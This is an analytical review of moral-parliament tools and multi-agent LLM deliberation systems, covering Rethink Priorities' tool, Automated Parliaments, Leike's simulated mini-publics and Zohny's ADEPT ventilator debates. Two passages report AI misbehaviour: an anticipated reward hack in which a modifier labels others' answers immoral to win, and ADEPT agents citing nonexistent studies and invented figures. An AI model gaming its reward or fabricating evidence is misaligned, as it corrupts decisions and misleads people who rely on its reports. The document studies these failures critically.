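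Mask mandates illustrate the difficulty of representing a right with a score. Clatterbuck and colleagues give mandates an autonomy share of −0.2 because they restrict people's choices. The autonomy and well-being shares must add up to 1, so the well-being share becomes 1.2. The Libertarian worldview has weights of 1 for autonomy and 0.2 for well-being, which makes the total 0.04. That is very low but still positive, so by this measure a libertarian should prefer compulsory masks to leaving the money unspent. The Utilitarian worldview gives autonomy no weight, so the penalty for restricting people's choices raises the mandate's total for these two shares from 1 to 1.2.

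### Four ready-made parliaments

*Navigating donation dilemmas* (Clatterbuck, October 2025) introduced four new parliaments and a version of the tool that lets users replace the worldviews, projects and headings by editing a spreadsheet.

The first uses moral weights from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell values preventing the death of a child aged five to nine 134 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. Rethink Priorities sets the value of preventing that death at 1, so the year of doubled consumption is worth about 0.0075. An income-focused worldview gives consumption ten times the weight. The two worldviews lead to different judgments about MiracleFeet, which corrects club foot in children, and Heifer International, which gives farm animals and training to poor families.

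| | GiveWell's weights | Income-focused | Income-focused, on a smaller scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiracleFeet | 1,299 | 3,633 | 363 |
| Heifer International | 826 | 8,183 | 818 |

The third column is an illustration. The designers made the income-focused worldview by multiplying the weight on consumption by ten, but they could have divided all the other weights by ten instead. That would have kept the same priorities and made every score a tenth as large. If the parliament has equal numbers of GiveWell and income-focused delegates, and returns don't diminish, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness picks Heifer with the designers' version and MiracleFeet with the alternative. The method requires a common scale for different theories, and here an arbitrary choice in a spreadsheet sets that scale.

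Rethink Priorities used this parliament mainly to see how allocations change when farmed animals count. With diminishing returns and only GiveWell delegates, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness gave Heifer about 18% of the money. Heifer's share fell after the designers added an equal number of delegates who care about farmed animals, and it fell further under maximin.

The animal parliament divides money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. It assumes that a million dollars can help 50 million chickens or 1.5 billion shrimp. One set of worldviews gives a chicken a weight of 0.46 and a shrimp 0.2, so before any adjustment for risk, spending on shrimp scores about 13 times as high as spending on chickens. Another set relies on features of the nervous system, such as the number of neurons, and gives a chicken 0.037 and a shrimp 0.00088, which puts chickens ahead. The worldviews disagree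 about how much each kind of animal can feel, and the allocation depends largely on their answers, which the tool takes as inputs.

The third parliament, in Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, applies the six health worldviews to infectious disease, maternal health and global health. The designers wanted to show that one set of worldviews can be used for many decisions, with experts supplying the facts each time. With equal representation and diminishing returns, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness gave slightly more than half of the infectious-disease budget to vaccine projects, while maximin leaned towards antivirals. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking bioethicists independently what each worldview implies, to see whether they agree, and asking members of the public which method seems fairest. Both tests would be useful because the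 tool currently shows what follows from six invented participants, and real people with similar values might still reject its recommendations.

The fourth parliament is about how to grow effective altruism. Its worldviews are strategies, such as building a mass movement or recruiting a small elite to work on AI safety. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* offers the parliament only as a template and doesn't endorse its conclusions, because there is no reliable data on how well the projects work.

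### From a teaching tool to real donations

The original tool was mainly for teaching. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which builds on the tool to divide real donations among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The new model scores each fund under several worldviews and runs up to nine aggregation methods. The organisation assigns a credence to each method and takes a weighted average of their recommendations. This avoids relying entirely on one method, but averaging is itself an aggregation method, and its result depends on the credences the organisation chooses.

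Nick Laing, a commenter on the announcement, worried about who makes such choices. He had used the language model Claude to assess the team's backgrounds, and its assessment was that they tilted strongly towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the researchers on Laing's list were not the main contributors and that he had chosen the aggregation methods himself. He said no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on these questions, which is why Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions, and he asked critics to identify specific inputs that are wrong. Laing answered that excellent researchers can still reach opposite conclusions when a project involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions.

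Davis is right that a specific error is better evidence of bias than a researcher's background, and open spreadsheets let outsiders find such errors. But many of the inputs are judgments that no outsider could prove wrong, and it is reasonable to ask who made those judgments.

Openness also depends on whether people can follow the model. The fund came with Donor Compass, a short quiz that recommends how to divide a donation. One user, commenting under *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund*, could not tell what 20% or 50% meant on a slider about AI risk. The quiz recommended a split without explaining how the user's answers led to it, and the advanced mode looked like a raw spreadsheet full of unexplained technical terms.

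## Proposals to let language models act as the delegates

Language models can write arguments and suggest new options, which the numerical delegates in Rethink Priorities' tool cannot do. Two proposals from 2023 would use them as delegates. One keeps the philosophers' parliament and gives each moral theory its own set of models. The other replaces the theories with models that imitate ordinary people.

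### A delegate made of three models

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) build each delegate from three language models. A generator answers the question according to the delegate's theory. A modifier edits the other delegates' answers to fit that theory better, while trying to keep them acceptable to every other delegate. An evaluator scores any answer from 0 (completely at odds with the theory) to 1 (completely in line with it).

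The delegates pass their answers around in a circle until each has edited every answer except its own. Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate this procedure with the case of twenty people stranded on a desert island with too little food.

| Opening answer | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Deontologist: equal shares for all | Utilitarian: shares that match each person's stated calorie needs | Virtue ethicist: the same, and nobody should lie about their needs |
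| Utilitarian: more food for people who contribute more | Virtue ethicist: enough for each person to be productive, and people should donate any extra | Deontologist: the same, but donating the extra is a duty |
| Virtue ethicist: food for those in need | Deontologist: food for everyone, with the neediest first | Utilitarian: the same, with leftover food as a reward for productive work |

All three evaluators then score the three final drafts, and the draft with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

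None of the final drafts include equal shares, which the deontologist wanted. The utilitarian modifier removed them in the first round, and that draft never returns to the deontologist. The deontologist's evaluator can give the final drafts low scores, but it can't restore equal shares as an option. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, a delegate could propose them again before the vote.

Ouwerx and colleagues describe their design as a parliament whose delegates debate and vote believing that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome, but the procedure they specify has no debate, vote or lottery. Its last step applies Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness to a shortlist of compromises, although they call that rule difficult to automate and name it as a rival to test their parliament against. They also want the parliament to be sensitive to stakes, but their scores measure how well an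 answer agrees with a theory, not how much is at stake.

The generators and modifiers would learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly tries a task and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that worked. A modifier's reward would rise with its own evaluator's score and with the total score. It would also get a bonus for producing the leading draft, but only if its own evaluator's score passed a threshold. The threshold is meant to stop a delegate from winning by giving up its theory to please the others. Ouwerx and colleagues foresee that a modifier might cheat by calling the previous answer immoral and replacing it with its own favourite.

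### Testing the evaluators

Ouwerx and colleagues built and tested only the evaluators. In August 2023 they showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, each with scores chosen by people for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers under each theory. For comparison, the same models scored the 20 answers without seeing any examples, using a single number for all three theories. With examples and separate scores, the error was 35% lower for Claude, 72% lower for Bard and 64% lower for ChatGPT.

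This is weak evidence that evaluators with several scores are more aligned with human ethics, although Ouwerx and colleagues call it strong. The examples alone could explain the improvement. A single number also can't match three different human scores. When one test question asked whether a harmless lie is okay, the human scores for the answer "no" were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best possible single number has a squared error of 0.45 here, about a tenth of Claude's total error on all 20 answers in the comparison condition.

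When given examples, the models still typically missed the human score by 0.22 to 0.25, which is enough to change a decision. Two of the human-scored examples contain almost the same question and can serve as the two options in one vote.

| | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one person to save many | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Refuse to sacrifice one to save five | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

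With equal credence in each theory, the parliament sacrifices the one person, by a margin smaller than the typical miss.

The human scores are questionable too. Rejecting the death penalty gets only 0.1 for utilitarianism, although Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, argued against the death penalty. The models in this test are more than three years old. Current ones would probably match the human scores better, but they would still be learning one small team's idea of what each theory implies.

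### A simulated jury

Jan Leike wrote the other proposal while working on AI alignment at OpenAI, but presented it as his own idea, not a company plan. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) starts from questions that chatbots already raise, such as what they should tell someone who asks about abortion. He would like these settled by mini-publics, which are small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems raise millions of such questions.

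Leike proposes recording some real deliberations and training a model to imitate them. Each participant would write a page or two about their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences. Leike prefers this to demographic data, because people in the same demographic group often disagree. The participants would discuss questions of value, and an AI assistant would help them with the facts. A language model would then learn to predict what each of them said and decided, given their background. To answer a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds would deliberate, and an aggregation rule would turn their conclusions into one answer.

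He imagines a button in ChatGPT for objecting to an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public to deliberate on whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into training. He estimates that gpt-3.5-turbo could simulate tens of hours of discussion for a dollar.

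Leike leaves open how to combine the agents' views. The agents could talk until they reach a compromise, or hold an ordinary vote, which tends to neglect minorities with strong views. They could also use quadratic voting, where each extra vote on the same issue uses up more of a voter's credits than the last, so people save their votes for what they care about most. Real voters might secretly sell their votes, but a programmer can stop simulated voters from doing so. A programmer could also make the agents more willing to compromise than the people they imitate, though Leike notes that this would make them less faithful to those people.

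He contrasts his proposal with the moral parliament, which he says assumes that philosophers' theories predict what people care about when they answer questions of value. That description fits a parliament meant to represent the public, but not Newberry and Ord's, which helps one person who is unsure what is right and who may want an answer most people would reject.

Leike's preferred test is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decisions as a real one. This is also the most expensive test, since it requires real mini-publics. He lists several drawbacks of simulated mini-publics: most people would never take part, nobody would be responsible for a bad decision, and models repeat stereotypes. He also thought it was technically difficult to simulate people changing their minds. That is a serious problem for this proposal, because without such changes the simulation would only record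 the views participants started with.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* raises two more objections. Companies might handpick the jury to get the results they want. The whole future might also be tied to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025, who might not agree to let anyone update the AI. Leike's answer to the second objection is to record new deliberations as moral views change. But the developer would decide when to do that and whom to invite, which makes the first objection more important.

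*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should stay out of formal democratic decision-making altogether. Leike also thinks people should always take part in important decisions, but he offers his simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest. Someone would still have to determine which decisions are important, which is itself a value judgment.

### Later work on both ideas

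Some later projects use real people where Leike would use simulated ones. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a language model trained on principles that came from members of the public. The project found evidence that the model moved toward those principles, but had no direct measure of how consistently it followed them. Leike had already discussed this kind of public participation, and thought a democratic process could write such principles but could not judge every piece of training data that applies them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* discusses using a model to help real participants find common ground.

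OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" sounds similar to Leike's proposal but has no jury. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the company writes a specification, and a model learns to think carefully about it before answering.

Other designs use prompts to create the delegates. The debaters in *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis* represent conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. The liberal model's instructions are to emphasise diversity and social justice, and the conservative model's are to uphold free markets. These descriptions are short lists of slogans, whereas Leike's are a page or two about a real person's life. *Looking for collaborators building a multi agent AI*, a forum post, proposes delegates for safety, law and ethics that never see each other's reasoning. A voting rule then picks the option that attracts the least objection. Isolating the delegates stops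 them from swaying each other but also makes bargaining impossible. By contrast, the ethicists and stakeholders in Zohny (2025), *Simulating Ethics*, debate medical dilemmas with each other.

### Who sets the credences

The credences in a moral parliament normally come from the one person it advises, but a chatbot with a billion users has no single person to supply them. Ouwerx and colleagues suggest adjusting the delegates' weights to the context and leave the details to future research.

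The weights can easily determine the outcome. In the vote on sacrificing one person, the parliament approves the sacrifice when the three theories have equal credence, but rejects it when deontology has more than 40% and the other two theories split the rest equally.

Leike's proposal weights moral views through the choice of simulated participants rather than through credences. He considers it natural for the participants to match the current population, but warns that this could reproduce existing inequalities of power. He also suggests rerunning each deliberation with different participants to see whether the answer changes, and letting users try this themselves. That would show people when the answer depends on who takes part, but they would still need to agree on which group should count.

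### Bargaining over a pretend lottery

Small groups of delegates get their bargaining power from the false belief that a lottery will decide the outcome. Ouwerx and colleagues' procedure would not create that belief, and they didn't test whether a prompt could. A model trained on Newberry and Ord's paper may also bargain as if there were no lottery.

The model may not need to believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, as long as it bargains as though one will. Agents in these simulations already speak for theories that the underlying model may not accept, so a designer could openly tell them to bargain this way. However, they might talk about the lottery without changing what they offer or accept. A designer could check for this by running the same negotiation under a lottery and under majority rule. If a delegate with 10% of the votes gets no more concessions under the lottery than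 under majority rule, the instruction isn't working.

Designers could also avoid the pretence by holding a real lottery and accepting the occasional unpopular result, or by rewarding compromise directly during training, as Ouwerx and colleagues plan to do with their modifiers. With direct rewards, the designers would decide how much compromise is worth, whereas in Newberry and Ord's parliament this depends on what the delegates can offer each other.

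### Ten models write laws

An experiment with simpler incentives gives some reason to doubt that agents will respond to a lottery. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had language models write laws for four cases about AI, including a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent whose rule won got 10 points. If no rule won, every agent got 5.

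This scoring rewards deadlock, because ten agents who all vote for themselves get 50 points between them, while a round with a winner produces only 10. Yet when ten different models played together, 90 of 120 rounds had a winner, and most of the models voted for themselves in only 15% to 33% of rounds. Perhaps they were cooperating, or they paid little attention to the points, in which case they may well ignore a lottery too.

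Hota and Jokinen also ran groups of five copies of the same model. These agents voted for themselves much more often than agents in the mixed groups did, up to 87% of the time for Llama 2. They also returned a previous supporter's vote 45% of the time, compared with 16% in the mixed groups. Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models makes agents less self-centred. But the mixed groups were twice as large, so agents voting at random would have chosen themselves 10% of the time there and 20% in the smaller groups. Group size can't explain Llama 2's 87%, but it completely explains the difference in "edge density", the share of possible voting links that agents used, which was 0.25 in the single-model groups and 0.11 in the mixed ones. When each agent casts one vote, edge density is 1 divided by the number of other agents, which gives a quarter for five agents and a ninth for ten.

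In the mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while the newer Llama 3 won one. If each theory's delegate ran on a different model, a theory could gain influence just because its model is good at winning votes. Using one model for every delegate would avoid this, but agents voted for themselves most often in single-model groups.

All ten were open models from 2025 or earlier. The experiment gave the agents no moral theory to defend and no stage for amending proposals or making deals, so it is better evidence of how models vote than of how they bargain.

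### Three parties write a coalition agreement

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) gave their agents definite positions to defend. They simulated the talks between the three Flemish parties that formed a government after the 2019 election: N-VA (the largest), CD&V and Open Vld. Every agent ran on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. The researchers trained a version of the model for each party, first to speak in the party's voice and then to prefer the party's answers to neutral or opposing ones. A search system also supplied passages from the party's manifesto at each turn.

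The agents negotiated on 22 topics, for four rounds each. A formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks in Belgium, drafted the agreement and judged whether there was a balanced consensus. Van Mulders and colleagues ran the whole simulation three times, then had another model, Qwen3.6 27B, trace each measure in the final agreements back to the manifestos.

About 44% of the measures came from a manifesto more or less intact, 14% were weaker versions and another 14% combined several parties' ideas. The remaining 29% had no basis in any manifesto. One was a target of spending 1.15% of gross national product on education. When Van Mulders and colleagues compared the simulated agreements with the real one, they found only 10% of the measures fully present in it and 36% partly present. Qwen made all these judgments, and no human experts checked a sample.

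Van Mulders and colleagues measured each party's influence by how many of its ideas survived and how intact they were. The parties' shares of influence were similar in all three runs.

| Party | Share of influence | Share of the coalition's seats |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| CD&V | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 28.2% | 22.9% |

The right shares are hard to determine. The coalition had 70 of 124 seats and would have lost its majority if any one party had left, so equal influence would also be defensible.

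N-VA's lead may also come partly from the choice of formateur. The formateur ran on N-VA's version of the model, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. In early tests, an untrained formateur favoured the moderate parties, even though it had figures for each party's voting power. Van Mulders and colleagues chose the N-VA version because it followed those figures more closely. The equivalent in a moral parliament would be letting the utilitarian delegate write the final compromise. An untrained chair wouldn't be neutral either, since its own biases would affect the result.

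It is also unclear whether the parties held out for their positions, because the influence score starts from the final agreement and doesn't count the manifesto promises dropped along the way. Van Mulders and colleagues trained their agents because they think agents with only a prompt are too agreeable to stay partisan, but they leave comparing the two to future work. Training delegates for moral theories would be harder. A party publishes an official manifesto, but deontologists disagree about what deontology requires, so whoever wrote the training examples would have to choose a version.

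## ADEPT: two panels of ethicists on who gets a ventilator

Zohny, a bioethicist at Oxford, used only prompts to give agents definite positions. His system, ADEPT, simulates a hospital ethics committee whose members each speak for an ethical theory or for people with a stake in the decision. He published it in May 2025 with two test debates. The agents all ran on OpenAI's o3 and differed only in their written personas. Both debates used the same case and options, but Zohny changed two of the six members to see how this would affect the argument and the vote.

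### The case and the committee

The case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. There are 32 ventilators for 58 patients, and the committee must choose one of four policies that Zohny wrote in advance. He summarises them in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about the study.

| Policy | Who gets a ventilator | Can staff move it to another patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | The patients most likely to survive, with a new assessment every 48 hours | Yes |
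| 2. Clinical and equity lottery | The patients most likely to survive, with a lottery for ties that slightly favours deprived areas and health service staff | The policy doesn't mention it |
| 3. One-shot allocation | The patients most likely to survive, assessed once | No, unless treatment becomes futile |
| 4. Instrumental value | As in policy 1, with extra points for essential workers | Yes |

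Each persona follows a template with four main parts: a principle, the core questions the agent should ask, the criteria it should use to decide, and the moves it may not make. A hypothetical Kantian persona might start from the principle that nobody may be treated merely as a means. The agent might then have to ask whether every patient could accept the policy, and be forbidden to justify harming one patient by the number of others saved. The personas are plain text files, so anyone who disagrees with Zohny's Kantian persona can rewrite it.

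In the debate, the agents give opening statements, write rebuttals and then vote by secret ballot for one policy. They can't amend the policies or propose new ones. ADEPT logs every prompt, statement and vote, so a reader can follow an argument from the opening statements to the ballot.

### Three changed votes

Four members took part in both debates. The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. A Kantian deontologist and a legal adviser replaced them in the second.

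| Member | Vote in debate 1 | Vote in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
| Disability-rights advocate | Policy 2 | Policy 2 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Policy 2 | |
| Care ethicist | Policy 2 | |
| Legal adviser | | Policy 2 |
| Kantian deontologist | | Policy 3 |

Policy 2 won both debates by four votes to two, but the disability-rights advocate was the only member who voted for it each time. In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist argued that regular reassessment would save more lives, and that safeguards could make it humane. The disability-rights advocate and the care ethicist objected to taking a ventilator from anyone who already had one, and the Catholic bioethicist thought this came too close to intentional killing.

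In the second debate, the legal adviser argued that policies 1 and 4 risked breaking British law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The nurse and the consequentialist then abandoned policy 1. The consequentialist had begun to count lawsuits, lost public trust and moral injury among staff (lasting distress from acting against one's conscience) as harms of withdrawing ventilators. The virtue ethicist moved to policy 3 alongside the Kantian. Both argued that nobody should take a patient off a ventilator for someone else's benefit.

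The consequentialist's switch is compatible with its theory. Lawsuits and lost trust are consequences, and people may die if patients stop trusting hospitals. But these consequences were just as relevant in the first debate, where the same persona voted for policy 1. The legal adviser may have pointed out something the consequentialist had missed, which is what a panel is supposed to do. If so, a much simpler method might have worked as well, such as asking a single consequentialist agent to list the negative legal and institutional consequences before it votes, much like Cooper and Velásquez's prompt to list the stakeholders.

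Another possible explanation for the consequentialist's new vote is that its estimate of the benefit fell. In the first debate, it estimated that reallocation would produce six to nine additional survivors. In the second, it put the benefit at under 2%, which is about one person if it meant 2% of the 58 patients, although nothing in the case had changed. With a benefit that small, a consequentialist could reject policy 1 even if the legal risk were modest. The transcript doesn't show whether the lower estimate led to the new vote or the agent produced it to support a vote it was already going to cast.

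### What the change of members did

Zohny writes in his abstract that changing the panel's membership changed the final positions of four personas who sat on both panels. His vote tables show only three changes, because the disability-rights advocate voted for policy 2 both times, though its reasons may have shifted.

He also presents the study as evidence that the perspectives on a panel can materially change the outcome while the factual inputs stay the same. The written case stayed the same, but the consequentialist's estimate of lives saved changed. If "outcome" means the winning policy, it did not change.

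The new members could have changed the result through their own votes or by influencing the others. If the four continuing members had voted as they did in the first debate, policy 2 would still have come first in the second, with three votes to two for policy 1 and one for policy 3. The evidence that membership affects how other agents vote therefore consists of three switched votes in one pair of debates.

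The design also makes it hard to attribute a switch to a particular member, because Zohny replaced two personas at once. The nurse's stated reason points to the legal adviser, but a language model's stated reason isn't always the cause of its answer. Zohny could have replaced one member at a time, for example by adding the legal adviser without the Kantian.

### One debate per panel

Each panel debated only once. Language models usually produce somewhat different text on each run, and in a debate an early difference spreads to every panelist. The first panel might have voted differently if Zohny had run it again.

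Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, measured this kind of variation in a simulated hospital department. Seven agents, nearly all on DeepSeek v4 pro, discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The agents' reports on each case were word for word the same in every run, and an agent playing the chair made the decision. When the chair had no persona, three runs with the same setup agreed in only half the cases. For a 75-year-old man with several possible causes for his walking problems, the chair chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and further tests in the third.

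The same experiment shows that personas can have effects far larger than this noise. In 60 runs per condition, the chair chose to operate immediately 57% of the time without a persona, 93% when instructed to act autocratically, and 2% when instructed to avoid decisions. The prompt for the chair's deputy also changed. So changing personas plausibly changed the ADEPT votes, but the chair in this experiment decides alone, whereas Zohny's new members could affect the others only through what they wrote.

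Some models answer moral questions more consistently than others. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 rarely changed their verdict when asked the same question repeatedly, while DeepSeek did more often. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare cases to 19 model configurations ten times per condition. The median share of answers matching the most common one ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question.

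As a rough calculation for ADEPT, suppose that each continuing member chooses between two policies and makes its usual choice 84% of the time. Each member would then vote differently in two runs about 27% of the time, and three or more of the four would change their votes in about 6% of repeats. If members make their usual choice only 63% of the time, three or more would change in about 26% of repeats. This assumes that the agents vary independently, but in a real debate one unusual argument reaches all of them, so several votes are more likely to change together. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for Zohny's result, though not an overwhelmingly likely one.

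A larger experiment found no effect from adding a persona. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 assemblies in April 2026 in which agents drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. Half the assemblies included an authoritarian persona called the Hegemon. With some models it opposed nearly everything, but the final texts covered the same mix of themes with or without it. With two of the six models, it voted for every provision and so wasn't an adversary. The choice of model mattered much more. Half of GLM-4.5-Air's clauses were about cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

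The Hegemon had little power to obstruct, because it had one vote under majority rule and a neutral secretary wrote the text. ADEPT's legal adviser also had one vote, but its argument appealed to concerns already written into the personas of the nurse and the consequentialist. Perhaps a new member matters when it supplies reasons the others already recognise, and not when it merely disagrees. Testing this would require repeating the debate many times with different kinds of newcomer. The four continuing members' opening statements could be written once and reused, as Bai and colleagues did with their case reports, so that the panels would differ only in what the newcomers added.

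### A lottery for the last ventilator

Zohny describes the winning policy as a lottery weighted for clinical need and fairness that avoids withdrawing ventilators for reallocation. The text the agents voted on differs from this description in two ways.

First, it is mostly a ranking. The 32 ventilators go to the patients with the best prognosis, and a weighted lottery only breaks ties for the last one. The disability-rights advocate worried that prognosis scores contain hidden bias, and liked the lottery's extra weight for deprived areas. But a patient whose score is unfairly low would probably never reach the lottery.

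Second, policy 2 never mentions withdrawal. A hospital following it could rank patients by prognosis and then either leave the ventilators in place or reallocate them. The nurse and the consequentialist moved to policy 2 to escape the risks of withdrawal, but only policy 3 explicitly rules out moving a ventilator to another patient. If the agents could have amended the options, they might have added a ban on reallocation to policy 2, and perhaps the Kantian and the virtue ethicist would then have accepted it too.

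All four policies rank patients by prognosis, so a member who thinks this unfair to disabled people could not vote for an equal lottery among everyone who might benefit, or for first come, first served. The disability-rights advocate's two votes for policy 2 therefore show only that it preferred that policy to the other three. Zohny would like later versions to let agents bargain, amend proposals and draft hybrid policies.

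### The panel and the public

Five years before ADEPT, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) surveyed 763 British adults about the same dilemma in *Which factors should be included in triage?*. In one set of questions, a patient had been in intensive care for two weeks without improving, and a new patient with better odds needed the ventilator. In three of the four scenarios, between 58% and 86% of respondents would have moved the ventilator to the new patient. In the fourth, where the patients' odds were 49% and 51%, 34% favoured the patient with the better odds and 37% chose to toss a coin. Respondents were also willing to give health workers higher priority.

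Of the twelve votes in Zohny's debates, two went to policy 1 and none to policy 4, the two policies that allow both reassessment and withdrawal. The panels could still be right, because a survey doesn't settle a moral question. Two weeks without improvement is also a stronger reason to withdraw treatment than a poor result after 48 hours. And people who discuss the matter may become more cautious. Wilkinson and colleagues cite community forums in Maryland that supported saving the most lives but were uneasy about reallocating treatment once it had started. Still, neither panel had a member who spoke for patients waiting for a ventilator, and a hospital that read only the two transcripts could think that withdrawal has little support.

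### One model behind six members

Two panels with different members chose the same policy, but their agreement may not make it more credible. All the members were o3, and Zohny acknowledges that a leaning in the underlying model could explain the result.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, found a similar leaning in 11 other models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. They wrote 208 dilemmas about rare diseases and labelled each option with the value it promoted. Every model favoured justice over patient benefit, autonomy and avoiding harm, choosing the "justice" option in 57% to 70% of the cases where one was available. Most of these choices were for equal distribution of resources. A simulated committee run on such a model might well favour a policy with "equity" in its name.

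The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues' category of equal distribution includes doubts about spending a large share of a budget on one patient, which has little to do with lotteries. They also framed nearly all their justice dilemmas as committee decisions, so their results don't show whether the models would favour justice as strongly when a doctor or patient decides.

A simple control would be to ask o3 the question many times without any persona. If it usually picked policy 2, the panels' agreement would be weak evidence of the policy's merits. Bai and colleagues found a clear case of uninformative agreement. With the autocratic chair, all three runs agreed in 85% of cases, but a chair that chose at random with the same strong preference for operating immediately would have agreed with itself in 81%. Renaming and reordering the policies would also help, since neither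 change should affect which one is best.

### Invented evidence

Zohny reports that some agents cited studies that don't exist and made up figures, including some for quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long patients live with how healthy they are. This matters for the consequentialist, which gave two different estimates of lives saved. A consequentialist's vote depends on such figures, so an agent that can invent them can support almost any policy without abandoning consequentialism.

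Other members may then build on the invented claim. The second debate depended heavily on the legal adviser's reading of British and European law. If that reading was wrong, two agents may have changed their votes for a bad reason, even if they responded to it sensibly. Checking the citations at the end isn't enough, because by then the false claim has already affected the ballot.

Accurate sources may also be hard to find. Zohny's paper cites a standard for community responses as its reference for National Health Service crisis standards. Wilkinson and colleagues reported in 2020 that officials had apparently rejected a draft national guideline on allocation, and that no official NHS guidance was produced. Zohny suggests connecting the agents to web search and legal databases, which should reduce the number of studies they invent. Models newer than o3 may invent fewer even without search.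 But a search can't supply the number of extra survivors under policy 1, because that number depends on assumptions about these 58 patients. The designers would have to put an estimate in the case file, or have the agents vote under several estimates to see which agents change their votes.

### Who approves a Kantian

Zohny writes that the choice of personas drives everything, and he asks who should decide whether a persona represents its view fairly. He suggests peer review. *Ethics Training Agents* used a modest version of this, a list agreed in advance of three general ideas that each persona should contribute at every stage of a discussion. Such a list can expose a care ethicist persona that never mentions relationships, but not a mistake shared by everyone who drew up the list. Outside reviewers from the tradition in question would be better placed to catch that.

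Reviewers would need to look closely at the criteria and forbidden moves, because explicit rules can have much stronger effects than a description of a persona's outlook. Bai and colleagues wrote each persona both ways. When the autocratic chair was instructed to keep plans short and avoid elaborate contingencies, only 40% of its plans included a fallback, compared with 98% for a chair without a persona. When the prompt described only a domineering character, every plan included a fallback.

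The invented Kantian above is not allowed to justify harming one patient by the number of others saved, so it could hardly vote for a policy that takes a ventilator from one patient to save another, leaving little to debate. Another philosopher might write a Kantian persona that sees no moral difference between withdrawing a ventilator and withholding one, and that persona could vote for policy 1. Both would appear in the table as "the deontologist". A precise persona also doesn't guarantee a consistent agent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that models told to keep to one ethical theory still contradicted themselves across nearly identical scenarios.

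### A laboratory, not an oracle

Zohny responds to many of these worries by describing ADEPT as a "controlled laboratory for moral reasoning", meant to show where values conflict and which arguments decide the outcome, not to give correct verdicts. A hospital committee could use it to try out different memberships and look for perspectives the committee lacks, then make its own decision.

This is a good answer to the objection that six copies of o3 have no authority to allocate ventilators. It also makes the fixed options and stylised personas less serious problems, since a committee can edit both and run the debate again. The arguments about moral injury and public trust are worth considering regardless of why an agent produced them. Members of a real committee would have to say whether they had already thought of them.

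But the claim that an argument decided the outcome is causal, and supporting it would require repeated trials and controls. ADEPT makes these easy to add, because the personas are editable and the logs are complete. For now, the two debates demonstrate the method and suggest a hypothesis about panel membership. Zohny also proposes panels on which a live clinician or ethicist could moderate, check facts or take part. On the second panel, such a person could have asked the consequentialist to account for the six to nine extra survivors. Later systems that build on ADEPT give human readers a larger role.

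## Systems that report disagreement to human readers

Zohny's ADEPT ends with a vote, whereas KITA AI, a later system, can end with a report that the agents still disagree and why. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *KITA AI* as a tool for policymakers, who read the competing positions and then decide themselves. The designers work at the United Nations University, the University of Pretoria and AI Singapore, a national research programme.

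### From a policy question to several reports

Suppose a city wants to close a riverside market that floods every year. (This example and the arguments about it are invented.) KITA AI first chooses a panel of personas. Unless the user supplies them, a language model suggests which demographic differences matter for the policy and gives each persona a value system. It might propose a trader, a shopper and a rescue worker but omit the farmers who supply the stalls. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that later stages can't recover a missing perspective, so they want the panel to include at least the prominent conflicting ones. But a policymaker is least likely to have overlooked those.

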